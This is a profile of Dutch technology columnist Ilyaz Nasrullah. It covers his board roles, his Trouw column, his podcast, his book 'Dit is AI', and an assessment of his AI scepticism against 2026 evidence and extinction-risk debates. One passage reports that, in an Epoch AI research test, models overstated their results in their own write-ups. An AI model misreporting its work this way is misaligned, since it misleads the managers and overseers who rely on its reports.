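# Ilyaz Nasrullah, technology columnist at Trouw

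## Education, technical work and board positions

Ilyaz Nasrullah is a Dutch computer scientist and digital strategist who advises organisations on which digital technology to use and how. Dutch readers are most likely to know him from his technology column in the daily newspaper Trouw or from his podcast and essay series "Welkom in de AI-fabriek" ("Welcome to the AI factory"). He also gives lectures and sits on the supervisory board of DEN, an institute that helps cultural organisations with digital change.

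Trouw began in 1943 as an underground newspaper of the resistance to the German occupation, and DPG Media now owns it. It appears six days a week, with a circulation of 85,833 and a reach of 205,999 people, according to the clipping record for Trouw's *De quiz die al decennialang ons denken over AI stuurt* (2026).

### Education

Almost all the public information about Ilyaz Nasrullah's education comes from one title and one job description. The title appears on *ir. Ilyaz Nasrullah*, the page where the speakers' bureau Speakers Academy offers him for lectures. "Ir." is short for *ingenieur*, and Dutch law reserves it for people with a university degree in engineering or a related technical field. In the present Dutch system, that means a master's degree. The similar title "ing." belongs to graduates of the more vocational universities of applied sciences. If the bureau uses "ir." correctly,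 Nasrullah completed a university degree in a technical subject.

De Correspondent, a Dutch online magazine, describes him as an *informaticus*, or computer scientist. No law protects that word, and people use it both for someone with a computing degree and for someone who works in the field. Together with the title, it suggests that he probably has a degree in computer science or a closely related subject, although an electrical engineer or applied mathematician who moved into software could also carry both labels. Neither Speakers Academy nor DEN names his university, degree subject or graduation year, and several Dutch universities award degrees that carry the title.

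### Working life

The fullest account of his career is two sentences in DEN's *Ilyaz Nasrullah*, an undated profile on the institute's website. It describes his roles as technical, managerial and advisory, and lists start-ups, large companies, governments and universities among the organisations he has "worked with". DEN names no employer, project or date, and does not specify which roles he held at which kinds of organisation. "Worked with" could mean anything from a few weeks of freelance advice to a permanent job.

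Speakers Academy describes his work more narrowly and in the present tense, saying that he advises start-ups, large companies and governments on digital strategy and digital innovation. Neither organisation gives the order of his roles, so the two texts don't establish that he moved from technical work through management to advice, though many careers in the field follow that path. The bureau's list doesn't include universities, which may mean that his university work is in the past, or only that the bureau had other customers in mind.

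A third profile, PublicSpaces' *Ilyaz Nasrullah*, introduces him to visitors of a 2026 conference on digital technology and public values. It presents him as a specialist in artificial intelligence and human-centred technology, meaning technology designed around the people it affects rather than mainly around efficiency. It is less clear how he acquired this specialism, since the three profiles mention no research papers or AI systems that he built. His technical degree makes it reasonable to expect that he can follow how such systems work, but it does not show that he has worked on them.

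All three organisations have a tie to him. DEN lists him as one of its supervisors, Speakers Academy wants clients to book him, and PublicSpaces gave him a place on its programme. Such organisations often ask the person for a biography and print it with small changes. Two of the profiles give a nearly identical list of start-ups, large companies and governments, which suggests that something similar happened here. Their agreement therefore adds little evidence, because both may well be based on his own account.

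Such pages are good evidence of who sits on DEN's board and which lectures a speakers' bureau sells. They also show how Nasrullah wants an audience to see him, as a generalist who has looked at technology from several sides. They cannot show how senior he was, how long he stayed anywhere or whether his advice worked, and a promotional text is unlikely to mention a failed project. Little can be inferred from the missing names, because consultants often keep their clients confidential and a hundred-word profile leaves out most of a working life.

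### DEN

His position at DEN is the best-documented part of his career outside journalism, mainly because DEN publishes a good deal about how it works. DEN, which describes itself as an independent knowledge institute, has focused entirely on the "digital transformation" of the cultural sector since 2021. This involves more than putting a collection online or selling tickets through an app. In *RvT toezichtkader 2026 en verder*, the framework for its supervisory board's work, DEN argues that digital technology requires cultural organisations to work in a completely different way, and that the sector is behind. Organisations that adapt can reach new audiences, and artists and other makers gain new creative possibilities.

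DEN itself mostly provides support. It develops tools and methods, brings organisations together to learn from each other, and advises on questions that concern the whole sector. The Ministry of Education, Culture and Science provides most of its money through the national system of long-term culture subsidies. DEN earns the rest from courses in its academy, commissioned work and events such as a conference every two years. Its turnover averages 4.2 million euros a year, and its budget rose in 2024. In January 2026 it had the equivalent of 14.6 full-time posts, plus freelancers, and it expects to grow to 16 posts by the end of 2028.

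Nasrullah has no part in running this from day to day. That is the job of the executive director, and the supervisory board has four tasks around it:

- It acts as the director's employer.
- It checks that DEN spends its money efficiently and can account for it.
- It advises the director and, where relevant, the rest of the organisation.
- Its members act as ambassadors for DEN's aims in the cultural sector, government, politics, business and the media.

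The ambassador's task is slightly at odds with writing a newspaper column, since the media are among the groups the board is supposed to win over. DEN's *Profile Supervisory Board* requires members to stay impartial and independent towards suppliers, other commercial parties, cultural organisations, government and politics. This rule matters for Nasrullah because he also advises companies and governments, though nothing DEN has published points to a conflict in his case.

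The board has between five and seven members. DEN recruits them through an open procedure, and the board may choose someone itself only if that yields no suitable candidate. An ordinary member receives 1,500 euros a year and the chair 1,900, so this is a side position. Among other requirements, at least one member must be an entrepreneur, at least one must know digital transformation from inside a cultural institution, and at least one must deal professionally with the digital transformation of society as a whole. Nasrullah's background fits the last description best, though DEN does not specify which member meets which requirement. He says he brings "expertise in digital technology and transformation from various perspectives".

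For 2026 the board has chosen four subjects to watch:

- DEN's new strategy and a sharper mission for the period after 2028
- the development of the organisation itself
- the way it applies the cultural sector's code on diversity and inclusion
- the control of fraud and other risks

Only the first draws directly on knowledge of where digital technology is going. The others are ordinary supervision that any publicly funded foundation needs.

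In his profile, Nasrullah names two challenges that digital transformation poses for the cultural sector. It affects how cultural organisations and creators earn money. He says it is also complex and requires people to rethink what they do, which sometimes leads to "cultural clashes". He asks how to make sure that the changes benefit everyone, "including the creators".

The point about complexity is close to DEN's own account, in which the sector finds the subject urgent and difficult. In his remark about creators, Nasrullah asks who will receive the new value that digital technology brings, while DEN's framework treats the technology chiefly as a source of value for the sector to take up. A theatre that streams its plays, for example, may reach a larger audience and leave the playwright no better off. Nasrullah does not say in the short profile how the money should be divided.

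DEN does not say when Nasrullah joined its board, but an undated news item about the departure of its chair, Hermineke van Bockxmeer, lists him as a sitting member alongside Lucien Brouwer, Eric Schrijvers and Norbert Bode. The item mentions that DEN had just begun to carry out its policy plan for 2025–2028, which points to the first months of 2025, so Nasrullah must have joined by then. A first term lasts at most four years and the board can renew it once, so his first term will end in early 2029 at the latest, if it has not ended already.

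### Cybersoek

DEN's profile lists a second board position for Nasrullah, at Cybersoek, an Amsterdam foundation for people who struggle in an increasingly digital society. Cybersoek began around the turn of the century as one of four hundred "digital playing fields" that a government project opened for people to meet and learn to use the internet. The government funded them for three years, and when the money stopped, all of them closed except Cybersoek, according to SIDN's *Everyone should be able to participate in our digital society*. SIDN manages the .nl internet domain, and its fund has given Cybersoek money for a training course, so the article is friendly. Its account of Cybersoek's survival is based on an interview with the foundation's director, Karien Sondervan.

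Visitors can walk in with a question or take a course, and Cybersoek has also offered language lessons for parents and homework help. During the coronavirus pandemic it added the Cyberbank, which works like a food bank for laptops. Companies, individuals and the government hand in old laptops, and a partner firm refurbishes them while training young people with poor job prospects. Residents with a Stadspas, the city's discount card for people on low incomes, can buy one for 20 euros. In *Uitgiftemedewerker Cyberbank Balie*, an advertisement for volunteers to staff the counter, the foundation puts the supply at 300 laptops a month and lists a team of twelve, including the director, with 20 freelancers and 55 volunteers.

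Cybersoek seems to have changed how it sees its purpose over the years. Sondervan told SIDN about helping people towards "digital self-sufficiency", which puts the task of learning on the visitor. The volunteer advertisement still includes an older text in those terms, but opens with a newer one in which Cybersoek "fights for digital justice". The change is clearer in *Lokale Verbindingen* (2026), a guide for civil servants that the Amsterdam research organisation Waag Futurelab made with Cybersoek and four other partners, including the city's public library. The guide argues that policy depends too heavily on self-reliance and skills. According to Cybersoek's entry, systems should adapt to people, rather than people to complicated systems.

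The guide draws on 38 interviews and a workshop. People who phone the municipality now have to get past a voicebot to reach an employee. One support worker described a woman who burst into tears when she learned that the official she thought she had spoken to was an avatar. Waag Futurelab estimates that about 20 per cent of Amsterdam's residents cannot keep up digitally. It recommends that the city design its services for them first, reasoning that the other 80 per cent will then have no trouble either. The interviews are better evidence of what goes wrong than of how often it happens, because the organisations that took part work with people who need help.

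PublicSpaces describes Nasrullah's own motive in similar terms, as the wish to use technology in a way that works for everyone. This similarity may explain why he joined the board, but it isn't evidence that he shaped the foundation's direction. Neither Cybersoek nor Waag credits him with doing so.

It is unclear whether he is still on Cybersoek's board. DEN's profile is undated and gives no start date, and neither the volunteer advertisement nor the Waag guide lists the board members. His role is also unclear, because the English term "board member" can refer to a member of a Dutch foundation's *bestuur*, which is legally responsible for running it, or of a supervisory board like DEN's.

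## The Trouw column and the podcast "Welkom in de AI-fabriek"

In 2023, the first full year of ChatGPT, the national newspaper Trouw published Nasrullah's article "Val niet voor de hype, ChatGPT is echt heel dom" ("Don't fall for the hype, ChatGPT is really very dumb"). In October he launched "Welkom in de AI-fabriek", a podcast by Trouw and the radio station BNR, and in November he wrote about its interviews for De Correspondent. Lectures, a conference session and a book followed.

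### The Trouw column

The best account of the 2023 article is in *Prachtige onbetrouwbare technologie* ("Beautiful unreliable technology"), the 2025 inaugural lecture of Pascal Wiggers, who leads a research group on responsible digital technology at the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences. Nasrullah had found that GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, could not play chess. He wrote that it began to produce all kinds of nonsense "in assertive language" right after the first move.

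The reason lies in how a language model produces text, which Wiggers explains with the quiz question "Do you take milk or sugar in your ..." Most people fill in "coffee", but many say "tea". A language model does something similar for every word it writes. It calculates a probability for each possible next word, picks one with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the process until it predicts an invisible symbol that means "stop".

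Earlier words change the odds. If someone has just asked for a cup of tea, the missing word is almost certainly "tea". The model accounts for this with attention heads, formulas that link each word to relevant earlier words, such as "sugar" to "milk" and "cup of tea". GPT-3.5 had 96 layers of them, so higher layers could find links between links. It also had 175 billion parameters, the numbers that determine the strength of each link.

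Those numbers start out random. During training, an algorithm makes the model predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, measures its errors and adjusts the parameters step by step. The resulting model can continue a sentence but isn't yet much use as a chatbot. Developers therefore train it further on sample conversations, and then on the judgements of people who compare its answers for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty.

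The training text undoubtedly included websites with chess tips and game analyses, so according to Wiggers, GPT-3.5 could imitate the jargon without any knowledge of the board, the rules or strategy. He found the same confident tone on other subjects. ChatGPT responded that he shouldn't worry about King's Day falling on Friday the 13th because superstition was no reason to panic, but the holiday is in late April. Language models also generated false claims about women prime ministers of the Netherlands. One was that the feminist Wilhelmina Drucker took office in 1948, but she had died in 1925.

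Chess was a good example for a newspaper article because anyone who knows the rules can see that a move is illegal, while mistakes in a smoothly written essay can be hard to spot. But a failed chess game can't support a claim as broad as "really very dumb", and even the chess result soon needed qualifying. In the following months, people discovered that an improved version, GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct, could play a game. Some suspected that it was secretly using a chess computer. Oddly, newer models then made one mistake after another unless the user gave them a clever prompt.

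In August 2025 the latest language models played a chess tournament against each other, with commentary by the grandmaster Magnus Carlsen. Experts rated them far below professional players and chess computers, and Carlsen said he beats ChatGPT easily. Still, Wiggers concluded that the days of "assertive nonsense" were over.

Wiggers also uses the article's title at the start of his lecture as an example of the sceptical side of the Dutch debate, alongside a 2025 opinion piece in Trouw by Tim Demedts that gives three arguments for refusing to use AI at all. Nasrullah's scepticism is one of several views on AI that Trouw has printed. Erdinç Saçan and Barend Last argued there in 2025 that people who lump all AI together miss its potential, and the columnist Ronit van Tijn Palache wrote that a night-time conversation with ChatGPT had brought relief. In the newspaper NRC, Sam Bogerd and Daan Juijn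 urged the government to prepare for superintelligent AI.

It is unclear when Nasrullah became a columnist. Trouw filed the 2023 article under opinion, a section that also takes pieces from outside contributors, so he may have written it as a guest. Wiggers called him a Trouw columnist in 2025, as did PublicSpaces in 2026. The organisers of an evening about his book in October 2026 also called him one, which suggests that the column was still running then. None of them mentions how often it appears. In his lecture, Wiggers quotes one sentence from the 2023 article and no later work, so the lecture doesn't show which subjects Nasrullah has since covered in the paper.

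### "Welkom in de AI-fabriek"

Wiggers knew Nasrullah from more than his newspaper writing, having been the first guest on the podcast. His episode, Trouw's *ChatGPT wordt niet veel beter meer. Waar komt dat door?*, is dated 21 October 2023 and lasts 41 minutes. Nasrullah interviewed six Dutch AI experts for the series. The Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences keeps a public record of Wiggers' contribution, but the record doesn't cover the other five guests or the essays that accompanied the podcast.

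Wiggers was a sensible choice for an episode on how ChatGPT works. His doctoral thesis, completed in Delft in 2008, was about modelling context in automatic speech recognition. When a word is unclear, a speech recogniser has to estimate which word is likely from the ones around it, so Wiggers had worked on a problem closely related to ChatGPT's central task long before the chatbot existed.

The episode's title translates as "ChatGPT isn't going to get much better. Why is that?" This presupposes that progress was running out, only seven months after GPT-4 succeeded GPT-3.5. An editor may have written the title, and it is weak evidence of what either man said in 41 minutes. As a forecast, it did badly. In his lecture two years later, Wiggers himself said that larger models perform better in a fairly consistent and predictable way.

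The lecture also shows where guest and host differ in emphasis. Wiggers agrees that language models string words together without real understanding, and he regards their made-up answers as standard behaviour that can't simply be fixed. But he finds it remarkable how often this method produces something useful. He wants people to treat the unreliability of AI as a starting point for developing and using it responsibly. His view is compatible with Nasrullah's warning about hype, but it leaves more room for surprise at what the models can do.

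On 30 November 2023, a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, De Correspondent published an article in which Nasrullah drew six insights from the interviews. If the episodes came out weekly, the last would have appeared five days earlier, so the article probably summed up the whole series. It covers how ChatGPT works, whether AI will take people's jobs and whether it is an existential risk, meaning it could cause human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster.

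Interviews with AI experts are better evidence on some of these questions than on others. A computer scientist can explain from published research how a language model predicts words. The effect on jobs depends as much on what employers and customers do as on the technology, and in late 2023 they had had only a year with ChatGPT. AI researchers disagree widely about the risk of extinction, so six other guests might have given Nasrullah a very different view of the dangers, even if they explained the technology in much the same way.

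### Lectures and conferences

Nasrullah has reused the image of the factory on stage. In a lecture offered by Speakers Academy, he gives a "sobering" look inside the AI factory. Its title refers to everything about AI that Big Tech doesn't tell people. The lecture is meant to help listeners judge when a tool like ChatGPT is useful.

A second lecture, which he also gives as a workshop, is about algorithmic decision-making, the use of fixed or learned rules to make or prepare decisions about people. He starts with an exercise that lets the audience experience what it is like to be an algorithm, then explains the principles and when an organisation should certainly not use this technology. This order suits listeners without a technical background, because anyone who has had to apply a rule mechanically will have noticed which information it leaves out.

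His third standard subject is human-centred innovation. He argues that the existence of the term shows that innovation usually has some other focus, and he discusses research in which that focus is often efficiency. The term could have caught on for other reasons, so his argument depends mostly on the research. According to PublicSpaces' profile of him, he considers innovation useful and necessary but objects to the unspoken assumption that every innovation is progress.

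Clients have also asked him to speak about addiction to dating apps, the literary side of video games, and pitfalls in European policy on decentralised identity, a system in which people keep their own digital proof of identity instead of relying on one central database. Speakers Academy gives no dates or clients for these talks. His range extends beyond the AI hype of recent years, and organisations apparently hire him to explain digital technology in general.

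The 2026 PublicSpaces conference programme listed Nasrullah as a speaker on 6 June at *AI in Our Own Hands*, a Dutch-language session about how writers and artists can regain control over generative AI. At DEN, he also raises the question of what AI means for creators. The session's venue was the Theatrum Anatomicum in Amsterdam's Waag building. The other guest was Daniëlle Arets, a professor of Designing Journalism and a member of the Council for Culture, which advises the Dutch government on cultural policy.

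The session built on a workshop, developed with experts from Waag Futurelab, in which participants worked on training language models. Unlike ChatGPT users, writers who train their own model control which texts go into it and can leave out work whose authors object. The model would probably be of lower quality, because large models owe much of their ability to amounts of text and computing power that no group of writers can afford. The organisers also put the less visible ecological and social effects of AI on the agenda, along with the question of what responsible ownership of a model would look like.

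### The book

Nasrullah has since written a book, *Dit is AI* ("This is AI"). Amsterdam's public library, OBA, and Global South Lens announced an English-language evening about it for 8 October 2026. Their announcement, *BOOKTALK || THIS IS AI* on allai.events, opens with the statement that AI is "not smart, not understanding, and certainly not all-powerful". This is close to the message of the 2023 article.

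According to the organisers, the book presents the technological revolution as an advanced form of deception and attributes it to financial speculation, flawed science and naive government policy. In this account, the harm falls on the Global South, broadly the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, and on citizens caught up in automated distrust by their own government. AI is also described as automating and worsening existing racial and social inequalities.

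The two halves of the argument are compatible, because a system doesn't have to be clever to do harm if an official trusts its output, and a bad system may well do more damage than a good one. But the announcement covers ChatGPT and government algorithms in the same few lines, although they can be very different technologies. An algorithm that selects people for a fraud check may be a short list of rules or a simple statistical model. Its failures are poor evidence about the abilities of a language model, and a chatbot's nonsense about chess is poor evidence about a welfare office's algorithms. Saçan and Last's objection to lumping all AI together would apply here, unless the book draws distinctions that the announcement leaves out.

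It may well do so, because the organisers wrote the text to attract an audience, and it promises visitors a "shocking reality". Global South Lens also had an obvious reason to put the consequences for poorer countries first, however much of the book is about them.

The organisers chose Oumaima Hajri as moderator. She is an AI ethicist and senior adviser at the Dutch Data Protection Authority, the privacy regulator. Hajri and Wiggers co-wrote a 2025 paper on ethical tools in media organisations, and the library had worked with Cybersoek on the Waag guide for civil servants. Several of the people and organisations that have given Nasrullah a platform therefore already knew each other, and most of them share his concern about who bears the burdens of digital technology.

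## His position on AI, and how it compares with the evidence of 2026

Nasrullah thinks people greatly overestimate AI and that the companies selling it encourage them to. His lectures and his profile at PublicSpaces show that he objects to treating all innovation as progress when much of it serves efficiency rather than people, but that he is not against innovation itself.

The shortest statement of his view on AI is in an undated Speakers Academy lecture advertisement, written some time after ChatGPT appeared. Big Tech companies warn that AI could wipe out humanity while competing fiercely to build it, and also promise that it could bring a glorious future. Nasrullah says neither vision makes any sense. He calls AI impressive, but also a good deal "dumber" than the reader thinks.

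### The case he makes

The interviews about his book explain these points more fully and can be dated. NPO Radio 1's *De valse belofte van kunstmatige intelligentie* (2026) introduced him on 10 October as a columnist who thinks AI will not live up to the high expectations. The station's companion article, *Kunstmatige intelligentie belooft veel*, gives his reasons. His main reason, unchanged since 2023, is that chatbots predict which words belong together and don't understand what they say. He therefore prefers the term "content generator" to "artificial intelligence".

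He also explains why people trust these systems anyway. Chatbots use human language and sometimes speak in the first person, so they quickly seem human. This tendency to see human qualities in a computer is called the Eliza effect, after a chatbot from the 1960s. He says the billions that investors put into AI add to the trust, while the industry too easily passes its technology's problems on to the user.

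The programme discussed a Canadian mountaineer who asked a chatbot for advice on a route and had to be rescued by helicopter. Nasrullah called the case typical of the trust people place in AI. It is a good example of a chatbot sounding like an expert without having expert knowledge, but one rescue can't show how often chatbots give dangerous advice, or whether people are misled more often by chatbots than by old maps or overconfident friends.

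He does see good uses for AI, such as helping to detect cancer early, provided that developers test it carefully. He thinks other sectors too often lack that caution. His practical rule is that organisations should not use a system for a particular purpose until it is clearly reliable enough for that purpose. Someone with a higher opinion of AI than his could accept the same rule.

His objection to politicians who let AI write important speeches is different because it concerns what the politician has failed to do, so a better model would not remove it. He argues that people expect personal involvement at such moments, and that "checking a text is not the same as thinking for yourself" about the message.

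In the journalists' magazine Villamedia, *Ilyaz Nasrullah over AI in de journalistiek* (Helt, 2026) summarised the book as a list of denials: AI is not profitable, intelligent, humanlike, objective, self-learning, autonomous or omnipotent. These claims need very different evidence. Company accounts can settle whether AI makes a profit, while whether it is intelligent depends heavily on the definition. Hardly anyone claims that today's AI is omnipotent, so denying it adds little. Whether AI can work autonomously is easier to test, and the tests of 2026 are directly relevant.

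The money spent on AI is a recurring theme for Nasrullah. In HP/De Tijd's *De AI-bubbel* (2026), he says that politicians, the media and business are far too uncritical, and asks whether he should stand by while hundreds of billions go into speculative technology. Trouw ran a piece on 24 September 2026 under the headline that squandering so much money in the AI industry won't solve society's problems.

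The Dutch argument about AI investment was already under way by then. In December 2025 a coalition of scientists, experts and civil society representatives responded to several investment proposals, among them the AI Delta Plan, in a letter to the parties forming a government. *Thoughtfully Shaping Our Digital Future* (Zaga, Guest, Dobbe and colleagues, 2025) argued that these plans often relied on assumptions without scientific evidence, and that a small group would collect the returns while society might carry the risks. The letter called for the government to analyse each problem before choosing a technology, and to set up a scientific procedure for checking claims about AI before spending public money on it. Its 753 signatures are a sign of serious concern among Dutch researchers and professionals, though they don't show how many of their colleagues disagree.

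### The lectures as arguments

The exercise in which Nasrullah's audience acts as an algorithm shows that someone who is only allowed to apply a rule can see that the outcome is unfair and still have no way to correct it. This is close to what happens in a welfare office with a fixed list of criteria. The exercise is less useful for judging ChatGPT, because a language model has no short list of rules that a room full of people could act out.

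According to Speakers Academy, in his lecture on human-centred innovation he contrasts examples of innovation for the system with examples of innovation for people, some of them moving. The examples make the difference clear but can't show how common each kind is.

In his lecture on what Big Tech leaves out, Nasrullah assumes that the audience has already heard the companies' side. That was reasonable in the first years of ChatGPT, when many managers knew it mainly from enthusiastic news reports. But advice on when to use a chatbot goes out of date as the models change. A manager who learned in 2023 that ChatGPT was dumb and never checked again would now be badly misinformed.

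### What AI could do by late 2026

Both of his rejections rest on the premise that AI is much less capable than people think, which would make it unlikely either to destroy humanity or to transform it for the better. Evidence about AI's abilities is therefore relevant to both. His publisher, Nieuwezijds, goes further, saying that his book *Dit is AI* (2026) explains why AI doesn't meet expectations and won't in the future either. Nieuwezijds also says he studied computer science at Delft University of Technology, so he should be able to follow the technical evidence.

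Two months after the book came out, that forecast already looked poor. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The newsletter Understanding AI (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that he had found it with the company's model, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

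This is almost the reverse of Nasrullah's chess example. Lean rejects any step that does not follow, so confident nonsense would have failed. Claude also could not have copied the answer from its training text, because no proof existed. Even if the model understood nothing, it helped to solve the most famous problem in mathematics, so its lack of understanding is no longer a good reason to expect poor results.

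The proof shows what a leading model can achieve when it works with an expert on a problem where a computer can fully check the answer. Alpöge guided the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The proof is much weaker evidence about the mountain-route advice an ordinary user gets, which nobody checks before the user sets off.

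METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tests a broader set of abilities. It measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR reported that this horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

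These results count against the claim that AI is not autonomous, at least for software, which makes up most of METR's tasks. "Content generator" is a poor description of a model that can complete more than a day's skilled work. But a model with a 27-hour horizon fails about half the tasks of that length. No hospital would accept that failure rate, so the figures are compatible with Nasrullah's rule about reliability even though they undermine his forecast.

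*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published in October by the research group Epoch AI (2026), provides the best recent evidence on his side. Epoch AI asked two models to invent an AI training method as good as one that human researchers had recently developed and the models had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 2 per cent. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, which makes their scores harder to interpret.

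Here the models had to come up with a good idea and test it, without a proof checker to confirm when they had succeeded. The percentages come from a single research problem, so they are weak evidence about research in general. The overstated write-ups matter more for Nasrullah's case, because they resemble the behaviour he has criticised since 2023, though the models are now far more capable. A manager who read only the summary would have been misled.

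"Dumber than you think" is wrong as a general description of AI in late 2026, though it may still be a useful correction for someone who takes every chatbot answer as expert advice. Many people probably now underestimate AI because they last looked closely at it in 2023.

### The extinction warnings

Nasrullah appeared on the radio programme Dit is de Dag on 25 September 2026, after weeks of warnings from Silicon Valley about uncontrolled AI. He called the warnings "opgeklopte marketing", or overblown marketing. According to NPO Radio 1's *Bangmakerij over AI is onterecht zegt Ilyaz Nasrullah* (2026), he thinks the danger lies in the people behind the technology.

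His lecture text contrasts AI companies' warnings of extinction with their race to build AI, and readers could conclude that the companies can't mean what they say. The companies may well be inconsistent, but their behaviour can't settle whether AI is dangerous, just as a doctor who smokes can still be right about lung cancer.

The companies' decision to keep building AI may not even settle what they believe about its risks. On the Dutch weblog Sargasso, Joost (2026), in *AI: Voor winst mag de mensheid wijken*, notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to slow development down and that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agree. Their companies carry on because any company that slowed down alone would lose the race. Joost finds this reasoning as jaw-dropping as the warning. Still, it explains how a company could sincerely want everyone to stop and keep going itself, because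 its competitors would build the technology anyway. A company that secretly thought the risk was nonsense would also keep going, so the decision is poor evidence either way.

The marketing explanation is less convincing for warnings from people who have nothing to sell. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety (2026), which itself campaigns on such risks, reported this in its newsletter *AISN #81*. In October, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), urging safety-minded staff to leave the leading companies.

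A sceptic does better to ask for evidence than to question motives. Coxon and Bengio could be sincere and still wrong. Nobody can check an estimate of extinction risk against past cases, because there are none. The same newsletter reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the risk above 10 per cent within a decade while judging current models low-risk. This is a personal estimate, and another well-informed person could arrive at a far lower one. Skill at mathematics does not give a system hostile aims or the means to kill everyone, so those claims need separate arguments.

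The sceptic can add that even sincere warnings may help the companies. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, criticises the story that godlike AI is inevitable and only tech leaders can keep humanity safe from it. In *Doemdenkbeelden domineren niet zomaar AI-debat*, published in the Belgian magazine Apache, Walraven (2026) describes how an insider predicted the apocalypse, chief executives called for a slowdown, and the same executives then visited the White House to make vague agreements about regulating themselves. He says the agreement was little more than 300 words long, and argues that attention to hypothetical risks makes people lose sight of the harm AI already does.

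This is a good argument for doubting the numbers and for watching who writes the rules, but it doesn't show that the warnings make no sense. The probability of an unprecedented event is unknown. It could be very low, but the lack of precedent doesn't make it zero. Walraven also writes that AI scientists answer "no" when asked whether people should fear extinction, but Bengio, who is also an AI scientist, answers differently.

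Nasrullah's view that the danger lies in the people behind AI is closer to the warnings than his word "marketing" suggests, because those people could build a system they can't control. Coxon's complaint was also about people, the leaders of two companies. The remaining disagreement is about how powerful the systems may become, and Nasrullah has a poor record of forecasting that.

### Is it enough to deflate the hype?

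Other critics of Big Tech object to this kind of scepticism for a different reason. Blix and Glimmer (2025), in *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, define AI hype as the promise that a tool can do something, now or soon, when it can't. Calling something hype is therefore a technical claim. They regard AI as a series of political projects, and argue that getting rid of all the hype would solve hardly any problems.

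Their example of surveillance shows why. The US State Department has used AI to scan social media and cancel the visas of foreigners whose speech it dislikes. The system will flag the wrong people, but if the aim is to frighten people into silence, the errors help, because anyone might be next. The software's owner may therefore not mind when critics point out that it is inaccurate.

They make a similar argument about wages. An employer can pay a skilled worker less once AI offers a cheaper substitute, even a somewhat worse one, as happened in furniture and fast fashion. Even the threat of replacement weakens the worker's position, so talk of automation puts pressure on employees as well as promoting the company to investors.

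Part of this applies to Nasrullah. The title of his 2023 article, the subtitle of his book ("The false promise of artificial intelligence") and the list of denials in Villamedia all concern what AI can't do. A reader could conclude from them that the problem will go away once people stop believing the salesmen.

The rest of his work makes the objection much less damaging. In the same Villamedia interview, he asks whether AI makes journalists' work more enjoyable or mainly cheaper, which raises Blix and Glimmer's point about wages. The publisher's description of his book mentions exploited data workers and harmed citizens, and calls for effective regulation. At DEN, he asks whether creators will share in the benefits of digital technology. Blix and Glimmer themselves say that many people who use the word "hype" know that exposing a false claim is only the start.

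They also underrate what exposing a faulty system can achieve. An official who learns that a fraud detection system often accuses innocent people may decide not to buy it, which would spare those people harm. This argument assumes that the buyer wants accuracy. It fails, as does Nasrullah's rule about reliability, when the buyer wants to intimidate people or lower wages. A surveillance system, for example, could be more dangerous because it is accurate.

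For such cases he needs his other question, which is whom the technology serves. This is also the part of his position that better models are least likely to undermine. If AI can do more than a day of a programmer's work, the programmer has more reason to ask who will receive the savings.
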